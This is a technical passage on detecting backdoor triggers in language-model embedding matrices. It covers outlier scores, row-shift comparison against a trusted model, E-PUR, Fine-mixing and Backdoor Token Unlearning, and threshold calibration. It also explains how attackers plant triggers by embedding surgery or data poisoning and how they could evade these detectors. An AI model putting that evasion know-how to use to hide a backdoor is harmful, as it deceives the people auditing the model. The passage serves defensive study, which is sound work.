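Using this distance to find outliers assumes that ordinary rows are all about equally far from the centre. That assumption does not hold, because a token's frequency affects the length of its row. Subtracting the average removes the shared direction but can make a very short row look normal. Among the five invented tokens used earlier, the unused token is closest to the average, at 1.57, and the rare tokens A and B are furthest, at 1.88. The auditor should therefore check unusually small distances as well as large ones.

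The Mahalanobis distance also takes into account that rows vary more in some directions than in others:

$$M_i = \sqrt{(e_i-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (e_i-\mu)}, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(e_j-\mu)(e_j-\mu)^\top$$

The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how the $n$ rows spread out, and the score gives a deviation more weight in directions where the rows vary little. If token frequency creates a direction of wide variation, the score gives less weight to differences along it, including any caused by tampering. Using the score also means assuming that the rows form one cloud, which is doubtful for a vocabulary with separate clusters for languages and code.

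The Mahalanobis distance can miss a large group of outliers because the group itself widens the measured spread. If a share $f$ of the rows is displaced by the same amount in the same direction, the displacement adds at most $(1-f)/f$ to each of those rows' $M_i^2$. For 2% of the rows, such as about 2,500 unused tokens in a vocabulary the size of Llama 3's, the limit is 49. In a matrix with 4,096 columns, $M_i^2$ averages 4,096, so the group would hardly stand out. A single displaced row can stand out far more, because its limit is $n-1$, or 128,255 in the same vocabulary.

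A local density score compares each row with its surroundings. If $r_i$ is the average distance from row $i$ to its $k$ nearest neighbours $N_i$, one such score is

$$L_i = \frac{r_i}{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in N_i} r_j}$$

The local outlier factor is about 1 for a row that has as much space around it as its neighbours have, and higher for an isolated row. It allows clusters to differ in density, but it relies on every harmless token having enough similar tokens nearby, which rare tokens with noisy rows may not have. The component that all rows share cancels when one row is subtracted from another, so it doesn't affect straight-line distances, but it makes raw cosine distances smaller.

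Duplicates can make local density scores undefined. If four rows are identical and $k$ is 3, each row's nearest neighbours are the other three copies, all at distance zero, and the score becomes zero divided by zero. The auditor should merge exact copies first or choose a $k$ well above the size of any group that might be present.

The last score measures how much of a row lies outside the main principal directions, which are the directions in which the centred rows vary most. If the columns of $P$ are the first $m$ of these directions, at right angles to each other and of length 1, the relative residual is

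$$R_i = \frac{\|(I-PP^\top)(e_i-\mu)\|}{\|e_i-\mu\|}$$

A row's relative residual is the length of the part of its deviation from the average that the main directions don't account for, divided by the length of the whole deviation. It runs from 0, when the main directions account for all of the deviation, to 1, when they account for none of it. The division keeps long rows from dominating the ranking. If the auditor forgets to subtract the average, the first direction may be the one that all rows share. Another direction can reflect token frequency, and tokens from a small language may have large residuals because they have too little influence on the main directions.

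The number of directions removed also matters. If the rows varied equally in all 4,096 directions, removing the first 100 would leave a typical residual of 0.99, and the score would be useless. The residual also exposes a poisoned row only if that row points in an unusual direction. Embedding surgery produces an average of existing rows, which may lie almost entirely within the main directions. An attacker can also train a row to pass a known filter, so a low score on any one measure is weak evidence that a row is clean.

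### Looking at the main directions themselves

The main directions can also show what kinds of text a model has learned. In *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, a preprint from May 2026, Hisashi Miyashita applied singular value decomposition to the output matrix $W$ of three models:

$$W = USV^\top$$

Each column of $V$ is a direction in the space of the model's final vectors. The matching column of $U$ gives every token a score for that direction, and the matching singular value in $S$ measures how far the rows extend along it overall. For each of the 30 leading directions, Miyashita listed the 20 highest-scoring tokens and computed the average cosine similarity between their rows. These are some of the clusters he found:

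| Model | Tokens in the cluster | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | English words in old spelling with a long s, such as "house" and "myself" | 0.88 |
| Gemma-2-2B | French plural adjectives | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Korean characters | 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Punctuation and words such as "the" and "and" | 0.30 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Numbers | 0.28 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Words in capitals, such as "INTERNAL" and "VALID" | 0.24 |

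Small differences between these cosines mean little, because the preprint gives two values for the punctuation cluster, 0.30 and, in its appendix, 0.41. The code lists only the highest-scoring tokens for each singular vector. Since the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, an auditor should also check the lowest-scoring tokens.

Gemma has a strange-looking cluster of eighteenth-century spellings, which Miyashita attributes to Google training the model on many digitised old books. When many tokens occur in similar contexts, training moves their output rows in similar directions, so they form a cluster that nobody planned.

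Such a cluster gets a large singular value because it has many members. For direction $k$, with $v_k$ as the matching column of $V$,

$$s_k^2 = \sum_i (e_i \cdot v_k)^2$$

If 2,000 rows each have a component of 1 along $v_k$, they contribute 2,000 to this sum. A single poisoned row would need a component of almost 45 to contribute as much. The leading directions therefore mostly reflect large groups of tokens, and one edited row can easily go unnoticed.

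Miyashita inferred from the matrix that old books were frequent in the training data, but he had no token counts to confirm it. Output rows also become similar when tokens are under-trained, which would have happened here if the tokenizer's data contained many old books and the model's data contained few. Either explanation is possible without an attacker. The same uncertainty applies to several clusters in Qwen2.5-1.5B that contain words Miyashita considered too offensive to print. He attributes these clusters to the pretraining data, and they were present both before and after instruction tuning.

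He also proposes a score for finding glitch tokens, the weighted projection score:

$$\text{WPS}(i) = \sum_k s_k\,|U_{ik}| = \sum_k |e_i \cdot v_k|$$

The second form follows from the decomposition and shows that the score is the sum of the sizes of the row's coordinates along the singular directions. A low score therefore mostly means that the output row is short. With a cut-off two standard deviations below the average, Miyashita found 9,819 candidates in GPT-OSS-120B, 5,543 in Gemma-2-2B and 5,885 in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

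The GPT-OSS candidates included reserved entries, Chinese gambling spam and a glitch token already known to Chinese and Japanese users. Ordinary web pages are enough to explain why the spam is in the vocabulary, though it may look like sabotage. Miyashita didn't test the candidates on the models, so the score has no measured precision or recall, even for glitch tokens.

### Clusters that belong in a healthy vocabulary

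Tokens cluster by writing system because text rarely switches between writing systems mid-sentence. After a few Korean characters, the next token is probably Korean too. A shared component in the output rows of Korean tokens lets the model raise all their scores together. These tokens can therefore be close to each other even if their meanings are unrelated.

Programming languages have the same effect. In Gemma-2-2B, Miyashita found clusters of closing brackets and semicolons, which often occur in the same places in code. GPT-OSS-120B has separate clusters for single letters after an underscore and for word fragments after a hyphen. An auditor who doesn't know these conventions could easily mistake the tokens in these clusters for random strings that someone planted.

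Byte tokens cluster because UTF-8 restricts where they can occur. A byte that continues a character can follow only certain other bytes, so the model learns to predict continuation bytes in similar situations.

These harmless clusters overlap with the groups that glitch-token detectors target. Li and colleagues found that tokens with characters outside the basic English set made up 37% to 46% of glitch tokens in the four models with the Llama tokenizer. In the three OpenAI models, 36% to 48% of glitch tokens were strings without letters. A group of glitch tokens may therefore be mostly foreign words or code symbols.

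An auditor can reduce such false alarms by adding each token's script to its label and computing the outlier scores separately for each label.

### Sticky tokens and the need for a specific test

Some anomalies, such as *sticky tokens* in text-embedding models, become visible only when the model processes whole sentences. These models turn a sentence into one vector so that a search engine can compare it with others. Repeatedly inserting a sticky token into one of two sentences pulls their similarity towards a fixed value (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Sticking to the Mean*). In Sentence-T5-base, the Romanian word "lucrarea" pulls the similarity towards about 0.8, whatever the sentences mean.

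Their definition is a behavioural test. Let $u$ be the average similarity between the model's vectors for single tokens. A token $t$ is sticky if

$$|\text{Sim}(s_1, I(s_2,t,n)) - u| \le \varepsilon$$

for all sentence pairs $s_1$ and $s_2$, where $I$ inserts $t$ into the second sentence $n$ times and $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance chosen for each model. In practice, Chen and colleagues used pairs with a similarity below $u$. They inserted each token eight times at the beginning, at the end or in random places, and scored it on five pairs. They then tested the top 2% of tokens on all the selected pairs.

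This procedure found 868 sticky tokens in 40 models, between 2 and 103 per model. About 7% were special tokens, and 22% contained characters outside the standard English alphabet. Others were ordinary words such as "carpet" and "village", which an auditor would be unlikely to pick out by spelling or expected frequency.

Sticky tokens can severely degrade a search system's results. Sentence-T5-base scored 28.64 on a medical retrieval test, 28.48 with normal tokens inserted, and 13.65 with sticky ones. UAE-Large-V1, a larger model, was much more robust, with its score on a test with scientific claims falling from 73.91 to 72.63.

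Chen and colleagues conjecture that a direction shared by all the vectors makes sticky tokens possible. They measured this direction in the last layer's output vectors, so it doesn't describe the raw embedding rows. In Sentence-T5-base, the difference in attention received by sticky and normal tokens grew from the middle layers onwards. A sticky token's raw row could therefore look normal.

Nobody planted these tokens, and their existence isn't evidence of poisoning. An attacker could still use one to distort search results without changing the model. Tests that ask a model to repeat, spell or count a token wouldn't reveal the problem, because a text-embedding model doesn't generate text. Only a test with sentence pairs measures the token's harmful effect.

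## Comparing each row with a trusted earlier version

An auditor with a reference model can measure how far each row has moved since the trusted version. Oddities that the suspect model inherited, such as a leftover fragment or a cluster of old spellings, appear in both models, so their row shifts are close to zero. However, harmless fine-tuning also moves rows, some much further than others, so the auditor has to estimate how much movement to expect from each token.

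### Matching the rows

The auditor should match rows by the text of their tokens, not by their position in the matrix. If a developer deletes the token at position 5,000, every later token moves up one place, and from there on, comparing by position would subtract the rows of unrelated tokens. The auditor must match the exact strings in the tokenizer's files. Decoded text is unreliable because many partial UTF-8 sequences decode to the same replacement symbol, and ignoring spaces or capitals would mix up "now", "Now" and " now".

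Tokens that exist only in the suspect model have no reference row, so their row shift is undefined, and recording it as zero would hide them. The auditor can instead measure their distance from a likely starting value, such as the average of all reference rows or the average of the rows for the pieces that used to spell the token. A large distance means the token was trained, which is normal if the developer gave it a function but suspicious if nobody can say what it is for.

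The subtraction makes sense only if the suspect model was trained starting from the reference, because separately trained models have unrelated coordinates. To check this, the auditor can compute the cosine similarity between each token's two rows. After ordinary fine-tuning, the similarity should be close to 1 for most of the vocabulary. If it is around 0 for almost every token, the reference is probably the wrong one.

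Both matrices also need the same number format. Rounding to bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, can change each number by up to 0.4%. If the suspect matrix is in bfloat16 and the reference has 32-bit numbers, the auditor should round the reference to bfloat16 before subtracting.

### Why the largest shift may be harmless

Write $\delta_i$ for token $i$'s row shift, its row in the suspect minus its row in the reference. Ranking tokens by the length of $\delta_i$ is tempting but often misleading. Since an untied input row gets gradients only from its own token, a frequent token gets many more chances to move than a rare one. Suppose that an attacker fine-tuned a model on film reviews and used "cf" as a trigger:

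| | "film" (harmless) | "cf" (trigger) |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrences in a sample of general text | 100,000 | 8 |
| Reference row | (2, 1, 2) | (1, 0, 2) |
| Suspect row | (2.6, 1.3, 1.4) | (1.4, 0.4, 1.8) |
| Row shift | (0.6, 0.3, −0.6) | (0.4, 0.4, −0.2) |
| Length of the shift | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Length of the shift relative to the reference row | 30% | 27% |

The harmless token "film" moved further than "cf", both in absolute terms and relative to the length of its embedding. But some movement in "film" is expected because the word occurs in a large share of film reviews, whereas "cf" should hardly have moved at all.

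The relation between a token's frequency and how far its row shifts depends on the model and the training. Bernas and colleagues found the reverse relation in the pretraining of Pythia and SmolLM2, so anyone auditing a generative model should plot shift length against frequency before choosing a correction.

### The E-PUR score

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-mixing*, corrected the shift for frequency in a method called Embedding Purification, or E-PUR. If $f_i$ is the number of times that token $i$ occurs in a large sample of ordinary text, its score is

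$$S_i = \frac{\|\delta_i\|}{\log \max(f_i, 20)}$$

With natural logarithms, "film" scores 0.9/11.5 = 0.08 and "cf" scores 0.6/3.0 = 0.20, so the trigger is now first.

The minimum of 20 prevents very rare tokens from getting inflated scores. Without it, a token that occurs once would have a divisor of zero. A harmless token that occurs twice and has a shift of 0.25 would score 0.36, above the 0.29 that "cf" would get. With the minimum, the harmless token scores 0.08.

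Zhang and colleagues use the logarithm because they treat fine-tuning as a random walk whose distance from the start grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, an idea from Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry. They count one step for each occurrence of a token in the fine-tuning data. The defender doesn't know these counts, so Zhang and colleagues assume that every token except the trigger makes up about the same share of the fine-tuning data as it does of ordinary text. The trigger occurs far more often than that because the attacker inserted it into many examples. If the attacker also edited the trigger's row directly, they assume that the edit is much larger than any movement during training.

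The argument supports the ranking only roughly. If a trigger should occur 10 times in the fine-tuning data but occurs 5,000 times, its count is 500 times too high. The theory predicts a shift only 3.7 times as long, because log 5,000 is 3.7 times log 10. A direct edit can produce a much larger excess because the attacker chooses the size of the edit.

The correction is also mild. The divisor is 3.0 for a token with 20 occurrences and 13.8 for one with a million, so a frequent token that moves five times as far as the trigger still ranks above it.

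Harmless tokens can break the assumption about frequencies too. If a hospital fine-tunes a model on patient records, drug names occur far more often in its data than in general text, so their scores rise for the same reason a trigger's score does. Counts from a public dataset on the same subject would be a better basis for the score than those from general text.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the score with a BERT model fine-tuned on SST-2, a dataset of film review sentences. The trigger scored 0.4353, and all other words scored below 0.1. If the score uses natural logarithms, the trigger's row must have moved by at least 1.3. The gap is wide, but it comes from one trigger in one model, and the paper doesn't specify which attack produced it. Scores also depend on the learning rate and training length, so an auditor can't reuse 0.1 as a threshold for another model.

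### Resetting the suspicious rows

E-PUR then replaces the 200 highest-scoring rows, or 0.7% of BERT's 30,522, with their reference versions. At most a few of the 200 belong to triggers. That would be a poor result for a list that someone has to review by hand, but it matters little for a repair because a harmless token gets back a row that worked before fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues got similar results with 100 rows, while resetting more than 1,000 could slightly reduce clean accuracy.

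They combined E-PUR with Fine-mixing, a repair of the model's other weights. Fine-mixing keeps a random share of the suspect's weights and returns the rest to their pretrained values:

$$w^{\text{mix}} = m \odot w^{\text{suspect}} + (1-m) \odot w^{\text{ref}}$$

Here $m$ contains a 1 for each weight to keep and a 0 for each weight to reset, and $\odot$ multiplies the entries one by one. The defender then fine-tunes the mixture on a small set of clean examples, 64 in most of the experiments. The defender raises the share of weights kept from zero until clean accuracy passes a set level. On SST-2, this level was 89%, and the defender kept only 10% to 30% of the weights outside the embedding matrix.

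With so many weights reset, a drop in attack success says little about E-PUR by itself. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran the repairs with and without it. They also added E-PUR to fine-pruning, an older repair that sets some of the weights to zero and retrains the model on clean examples. The table gives the attack success rates on SST-2, which were all 100% before any repair:

| Attack | Fine-pruning alone | Fine-pruning with E-PUR | Fine-mixing alone | Fine-mixing with E-PUR |
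|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-row poisoning (Yang and colleagues) | 100% | 10.98% | 44.63% | 14.25% |
| Embedding surgery (Kurita and colleagues) | 100% | 9.23% | 11.71% | 14.64% |
| Trigger word planted through training data | 100% | 100% | 17.12% | 14.19% |
| Trigger sentence planted through training data | 100% | 100% | 37.61% | 17.78% |

The results with fine-pruning show the effect of resetting the rows most clearly. The reset removed the backdoor when the attacker had edited the embedding matrix, but did nothing when the attacker had only poisoned the data. The remaining 9% to 11% is roughly what ordinary mistakes would produce in a model with 89% accuracy. The pattern was the same in three further attacks, in which the attacker trained the backdoored model from scratch instead of starting from a clean one.

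Most of the improvement against poisoned data came from Fine-mixing. Across all seven attacks, Fine-mixing alone lowered the average attack success rate from 100% to 25%, and adding E-PUR lowered it by another 8 to 9 points. E-PUR helped most against single-row poisoning, but for embedding surgery the rate was slightly higher with E-PUR than without it.

One variant of Fine-mixing keeps the weights that changed most, on the theory that they matter most for the task. Single-row poisoning still succeeded 100% of the time against this variant, presumably because it kept the poisoned row. With E-PUR, the success rate fell to 13.55%.

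With only 8 or 16 clean examples, the combined repair lost a lot of accuracy and left the backdoor in place. It also worked less well on tasks that compare two sentences, even though Zhang and colleagues accepted a loss of about ten points of accuracy there. In a model trained from scratch to match questions with passages, a trigger sentence still worked 86% of the time after a repair with 64 examples, and 22% of the time with 512.

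An attacker who knows about E-PUR can also penalise movement of the trigger's row during training. Zhang and colleagues tested this attack, and the full repair still reduced its success rate to 21.85% on SST-2 and 32.48% on the question task. They don't report how many trigger rows remained among the top 200, so it's unclear whether the score still found the trigger.

### Scoring single weights

A year later, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Theory as a Scalpel*, replaced the random choice of weights in Fine-mixing with a score for each one. Their method, Fine-purifying, compares how far a weight moved with how much it matters on clean data:

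$$r_j = \frac{\delta_j^2}{H_j}$$

Here $\delta_j$ is the change in a single weight, and $H_j$ is the curvature of the model's error on clean examples, estimated from the squared gradient. A weight gets a high score if it changed a lot but has little effect on that error. Fine-purifying converts the score into a probability that the weight is clean and keeps that fraction of the change.

For an embedding row, curvature plays a role similar to that of frequency in E-PUR. A rare token has small gradients on clean data, so any movement of its row looks suspicious. But if a token is missing from the small clean dataset, its estimated curvature is zero, and its score is not finite unless the software adds a small constant.

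In BERT models with trigger words, Fine-purifying left an average attack success rate of 31.82% across four tasks, compared with 39.75% for Fine-mixing. For trigger sentences, the rates were 25.78% and 52.07%. Fine-purifying lowered clean accuracy by about six points. With this method, the defender can also use another pretrained version of the same size and design when the exact starting model isn't available. This can work for a repair, but it would make the row shift hard to interpret because the shift would include every difference between the two versions.

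### Training only the embeddings

When an attacker poisons data and the whole model trains on it, the trigger's row may not move much further than other rows. *Backdoor Token Unlearning* (Jiang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to enlarge the difference, for a defender who has the suspicious training data and wants to train a clean model on it.

In one experiment, BERT was trained on SST-2 after 10% of the data was poisoned with rare trigger words. When all weights could change, the embedding rows for the trigger words moved about 0.01 further on average than clean rows. When only the embedding matrix could change, the gap was almost 0.1.

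A likely reason is that later layers can normally learn the link between the trigger and the target label. Once they have, the error on poisoned examples is small, and little gradient reaches the trigger's row. If the later layers are frozen, only the embedding rows can learn the link. The trigger always occurs with the same label in the poisoned examples, so its gradients add up, while those of most ordinary words partly cancel.

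Backdoor Token Unlearning uses this effect in three rounds, each of which ranks tokens by how far their rows moved and flags those at the top:

1. Train only the embedding matrix of the full model on the suspicious data.
2. Remove the encoder, which is the stack of layers between the embedding matrix and the final classifier, and train the embedding matrix again.
3. Remove the tokens flagged in round 2 from the data, and repeat the training without the encoder.

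The suspicious set contains every token flagged in any round, except special tokens. In each round, Jiang and colleagues trained for one pass through the data, about 216 steps on SST-2.

Removing the encoder helps with simple triggers because a token can then no longer influence the label through its combination with other words. After the repair, trigger words still worked 17.21% of the time with round 1 alone, compared with 7.81% with round 2 alone. Round 1 was better against triggers that consist of a sentence structure, which still worked 29.89% of the time, compared with 37.49% for round 2. This conflicts with the paper's description of the method, which assigns complex triggers to round 3.

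The ranking does not correct for frequency, but Jiang and colleagues tested whether frequency could explain the movement. They inserted trigger words into 5% or 10% of the examples, first without changing any labels and then with the labels changed to the attacker's target. The rows moved significantly further when the labels changed, and the number of insertions made little difference, so the movement was mainly caused by the association with a label. A harmless word strongly associated with a label, such as "dull" in film reviews, could also move far enough to enter the suspicious set.

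### Replacing part of a row

After finding suspicious tokens, Backdoor Token Unlearning replaces only the numbers in their rows that changed most. It takes the replacements from the padding token, which fills up short texts in a batch and carries no meaning. Let $\bar d$ be the average distance that rows moved across the whole vocabulary. If $e_{ij}$ and $e_{ij}'$ are the $j$-th number in token $i$'s row before and after training, and $p_j$ is the matching number in the padding token's row, then the new value is

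$$e_{ij}^{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} e_{ij}' & \text{if } |e_{ij}'-e_{ij}| < \bar d \\ p_j & \text{if } |e_{ij}'-e_{ij}| \ge \bar d \end{cases}$$

For example, suppose $\bar d$ is 0.02 and a row of four numbers changed by 0.03, 0.01, −0.05 and 0. The method replaces the first and third numbers and keeps the other two.

The rule is quite strict, because it compares the change in one number with the distance moved by whole rows. If a row moved $k$ times the average distance $\bar d$, at most $k^2$ of its numbers can have changed by $\bar d$ or more. In BERT, a row that moved five times the average distance therefore has at most 25 of its 768 numbers replaced. After the replacement, the defender fine-tunes the model on a small amount of clean data at a very low learning rate.

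Jiang and colleagues tested the method on BERT with four types of trigger. The table shows attack success rates before and after:

| Dataset | Rare words | Fixed sentence | Writing style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 100% → 5.97% | 100% → 5.50% | 54.72% → 6.79% | 90.46% → 24.36% |
| OLID (offensive posts) | 100% → 4.04% | 100% → 5.17% | 52.33% → 5.33% | 97.61% → 12.77% |
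| AG News (news topics) | 100% → 0.83% | 100% → 1.58% | 73.72% → 11.47% | 100% → 37.39% |

Clean accuracy never fell by more than 0.68 points, and it rose in some cases. The method worked best against triggers made of fixed words or sentences. It also weakened triggers based on style or structure, which have no fixed wording, because the poisoned texts often contain the same conjunctions, such as "when" and "if". On AG News, it was much less effective against sentence-structure triggers than CUBE, a defence that clusters the training examples and removes suspicious ones. CUBE lowered the attack success rate to 3.87%, though its clean accuracy was about three points lower.

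There is less evidence for larger models. On LLaMA2-7B with SST-2, the attack success rate after the defence was 5.17% when the trigger was a fixed sentence (clean accuracy 91.76%) and 22.09% when it was a sentence structure (clean accuracy 93.28%). Jiang and colleagues give no rates for an undefended LLaMA2-7B, so the size of the improvement is unknown. In GPT-2, the fixed sentence still worked 25.78% of the time after the defence. All these experiments concern classification, and Jiang and colleagues leave open whether the method works for more advanced language models.

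They also made the attack harder to detect. With only 0.7% of SST-2 poisoned, or about 48 sentences, a trigger sentence worked 92.37% of the time without a defence and 7.36% with the defence. The best of the six other defences tested reduced the success rate to 38.27%. A longer and more complex trigger did no better against the defence (7.18%), but five different trigger sentences for the same label still worked 25.08% of the time.

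### Whether 0.05 means 5% or 0.05%

A threshold $\alpha$, which Jiang and colleagues set to 0.05, determines how many rows each round flags. The text describes the flagged tokens as the top $\alpha$%, which would be 0.05% of the vocabulary, or 15 of BERT's rows. But the pseudocode in the appendix multiplies the vocabulary size by $\alpha$, which would give 5%, or 1,526 rows. The three rounds can flag different tokens, so the total could be as high as about 45 rows under the first reading or about 4,600 under the second.

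An experiment on SST-2 varied the threshold. Each result gives the attack success rate, followed by clean accuracy:

| $\alpha$ | Rows per round if $\alpha$ is a percentage | Rows per round if $\alpha$ is a fraction | Fixed sentence | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | – | 100%, 91.03% | 91.52%, 90.75% |
| 0.03 | 9 | 916 | 5.91%, 91.05% | 37.91%, 90.56% |
| 0.05 | 15 | 1,526 | 4.84%, 90.96% | 24.77%, 90.17% |
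| 0.10 | 31 | 3,052 | 4.87%, 87.56% | 15.96%, 89.73% |

These results don't show how many rows the method changed. Changing thousands of rows would naturally seem to explain the loss of 3.5 points of accuracy at 0.10, but changing a few dozen could also cause it if they belong to the words that express praise or criticism most clearly.

In another experiment in the same paper, Jiang and colleagues replaced suspicious rows completely with the padding token's row, and accuracy fell only from 91.03% to 90.24%. If this variant covered all flagged tokens, they can hardly have flagged 5% of the rows. The 1,526 rows that change most when a model learns to judge film reviews would include most of the words that express an opinion, and a model couldn't classify 90% of the reviews correctly with all those rows replaced by padding.

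Another clue is that accuracy was lower with trigger words than with a trigger sentence, which they attribute to more clean tokens being flagged. A trigger sentence such as "I watched a 3D movie" has about five tokens, which take places on the list that clean tokens would otherwise fill. That matters on a list of 15 tokens but not on one of 1,526. The threshold therefore most likely means 0.05%, and the pseudocode seems to have lost a percent sign. Anyone who reuses the method should confirm this in the published code.

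### When restoring the row isn't enough

Jiang and colleagues also tried E-PUR's repair, which replaces the suspicious rows with their pretrained versions. The trigger sentence still worked 99.88% of the time, compared with 4.91% when they used the padding token's row instead and 13.82% when they added random noise to the rows.

The difference arises because poisoned training also changes the later layers. A pretrained row for "movie" still identifies the word, and the later layers have learned to react to it. Replacing that row with the padding token's row makes the word unrecognisable, so the later layers don't react. This agrees with the fine-pruning results of Zhang and colleagues, in which resetting rows stopped backdoors made by direct edits but not those made by poisoned data. If a backdoor survives after a token's row is restored, the token may still be the trigger, so an auditor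 shouldn't clear it on that basis.

Blanking out a row prevents the model from processing that word, a problem that restoring the row avoids. Partial replacement is a compromise. For triggers based on sentence structure, it preserved slightly more accuracy than full replacement (90.47% against 89.70%) and left a lower attack success rate (24.91% against 29.71%).

Jiang and colleagues also checked whether a similar repair would work elsewhere in BERT. They took each of the five lowest layers in turn and zeroed the weights that had changed more than average. Accuracy fell to between 50% and 81%, and the backdoors often survived. They conclude that changes outside the embedding matrix have little to do with the backdoor. The experiment only weakly supports this, since zeroing many weights in a layer would damage any model.

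### What each method requires

| | E-PUR | Backdoor Token Unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted model | The pretrained version of the suspect | The model from which the defender starts training |
| Token frequencies | Needed | Not needed |
| Suspicious training data | Not needed | Needed |
| Work to find suspicious rows | One subtraction per row | Three rounds of training |
| Clean examples | Only for Fine-mixing | Needed for the final repair |

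Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model usually has no access to its training data and can use only E-PUR. E-PUR also covers attackers who edit the matrix after training, since the row shift includes any edit they make. A developer who has received a dataset from an untrusted source has the data but no suspect model yet. Training only the embeddings can reveal triggers before the developer trains the whole model.

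An auditor inside the organisation that trained a suspect model may be able to use both methods. If a token has a high E-PUR score but its row barely moves when the auditor trains only the embeddings on the recorded data, those data probably don't explain the shift. Someone may have edited the row directly, or the records may be incomplete. If the row moves far in both tests, the auditor can look up the recorded examples that contain the token.

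E-PUR finds nothing if the attacker froze the embedding matrix, because every row shift is then zero and any trace of the trigger is in other weights. If the auditor has the poisoned data, embedding-only training can still flag the trigger, because it measures how the data move the rows and doesn't depend on how the attacker trained the model.

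## Setting thresholds, counting false alarms and confirming a flag

The scores described so far rank tokens by how suspicious their rows look, and the auditor has to set the threshold for flagging them. Poisoned tokens are so rare that even an accurate rule flags mostly harmless ones. Before choosing a threshold, the auditor needs to know how often the rule flags clean tokens and clean models, and what will happen to the flagged tokens. Flagged tokens still need to be tested on the model, because only the test results can justify an accusation of poisoning.

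### Why most flags are harmless

Suppose that a vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, of which three are triggers. A rule flags all three triggers and 1% of the harmless tokens, or about 500. Its precision is

$$\frac{3}{3 + 0.01 \times 49{,}997} \approx 0.6\%$$

The rule classifies 99% of all tokens correctly, yet it produces about 167 false alarms for each trigger. To reach 50% precision, it could flag only three harmless tokens in the whole vocabulary, a false-alarm rate of 0.006%.

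The base-rate fallacy is judging a detector without accounting for how rare its target is. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) lists it as a common pitfall and gives the example of a detector with a 99% true-positive rate and a 1% false-positive rate. Stefan Axelsson warned about the same problem in a 2000 paper on intrusion detection. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) reports that most machine-learning detectors still had false-alarm rates of around one in 100, with rare exceptions as low as one in 1,000. Even at one in 1,000, the rule above would flag 50 harmless tokens, and its precision would be 5.7%.

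### False alarms per token and per model

Someone who screens many downloaded models also needs to know how often the rule flags at least one token in a clean model. If the rule flags each harmless token with probability $f$, independently of the others, then the chance of at least one false alarm among $n$ tokens is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

For 50,000 tokens, this gives:

| False-alarm rate per token | Average false alarms per clean model | Clean models with at least one | Precision with three triggers |
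|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | Practically all | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 50 | Practically all | 5.7% |
| 0.01% | 5 | 99.3% | 38% |
| 0.001% | 0.5 | 39% | 86% |
| 0.0001% | 0.05 | 5% | 98% |

A rule that wrongly flags one harmless token in 10,000 still flags at least one token in nearly every clean model. In practice, it may flag somewhat fewer clean models, because similar tokens tend to exceed the threshold together. For example, several hundred reserved tokens might all exceed it in one model and none in the next.

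The auditor can control the per-model rate directly by recording the highest token score in each of $n$ clean models. If $M$ is the highest score in the suspect and $M_1, \dots, M_n$ are those in the clean models, the conformal p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + (\text{number of clean models with } M_j \ge M)}{n+1}$$

If the suspect is clean and comparable to the other models, $p$ is 5% or less in at most 5% of cases. However, as *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) points out, $p$ can't be smaller than $1/(n+1)$. With five clean models, $p$ is at least 17%, however extreme the suspect's score is. Reaching 5% takes at least 19 clean models.

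An auditor who wants a list of tokens can instead limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among all flags. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes how to do this with conformal p-values, which depend on one another because they all use the same calibration data. To flag three tokens out of 50,000 at a false discovery rate of 10%, the standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure requires p-values of at most 0.000006. P-values that small require at least 166,666 clean scores. Five clean models provide 250,000 token scores, but pooling them makes sense only if the scores of common words, rare words and reserved tokens are comparable.

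A defence can have a low false-alarm rate per model but also low precision per token. *Patronus* (2025) describes a defence that searches for triggers by running the model. The defence flagged none of 15 clean models, but in backdoored models, attackers had planted only 52.5% of the triggers it flagged. The rest appear to be by-products of training with several triggers at once, and some may set off the backdoor even though nobody chose them. With only 15 clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate per model could still be as high as 18%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 5% at the same confidence level would take 59 clean models without a false alarm.

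### Calibrating on comparable tokens and models

A single threshold for the whole vocabulary can produce many false alarms among the tokens that matter most, even when the overall rate is low. Suppose 5,000 of the 50,000 tokens are rare and have noisy rows. A threshold that flags 500 harmless tokens might flag 450 of the rare ones and 50 of the others. The overall rate is 1%, but it is 9% for rare tokens and about 0.1% for the rest. The auditor should group tokens by frequency and category and set a threshold for each group. The groups should come from the trusted tokenizer and from word counts in outside text, because an attacker can manipulate the rows of the suspect model.

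Clean models provide a more specific baseline because they show how far harmless training moves each individual token. Khilar scores tokens this way, using weights beyond the embedding matrix, and the same calculation works for row shifts. If $d_i$ is the length of token $i$'s row shift in the suspect, and $\mu_i$ and $s_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of that token's shift lengths in the clean models, the standardised score is

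$$z_i = \frac{d_i-\mu_i}{s_i}$$

In the earlier example of a film review model, the harmless token "film" had a shift of 0.9 and the trigger "cf" had a shift of 0.6. Suppose that the auditor fine-tunes five clean models on film reviews:

| Token | Shifts in five clean models | Mean | Standard deviation | Shift in suspect | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "film" | 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.071 | 0.9 | 0 |
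| "cf" | 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.0071 | 0.6 | 82 |

The movement of "film" is exactly what clean training produces, while "cf" has moved 30 times as far as usual.

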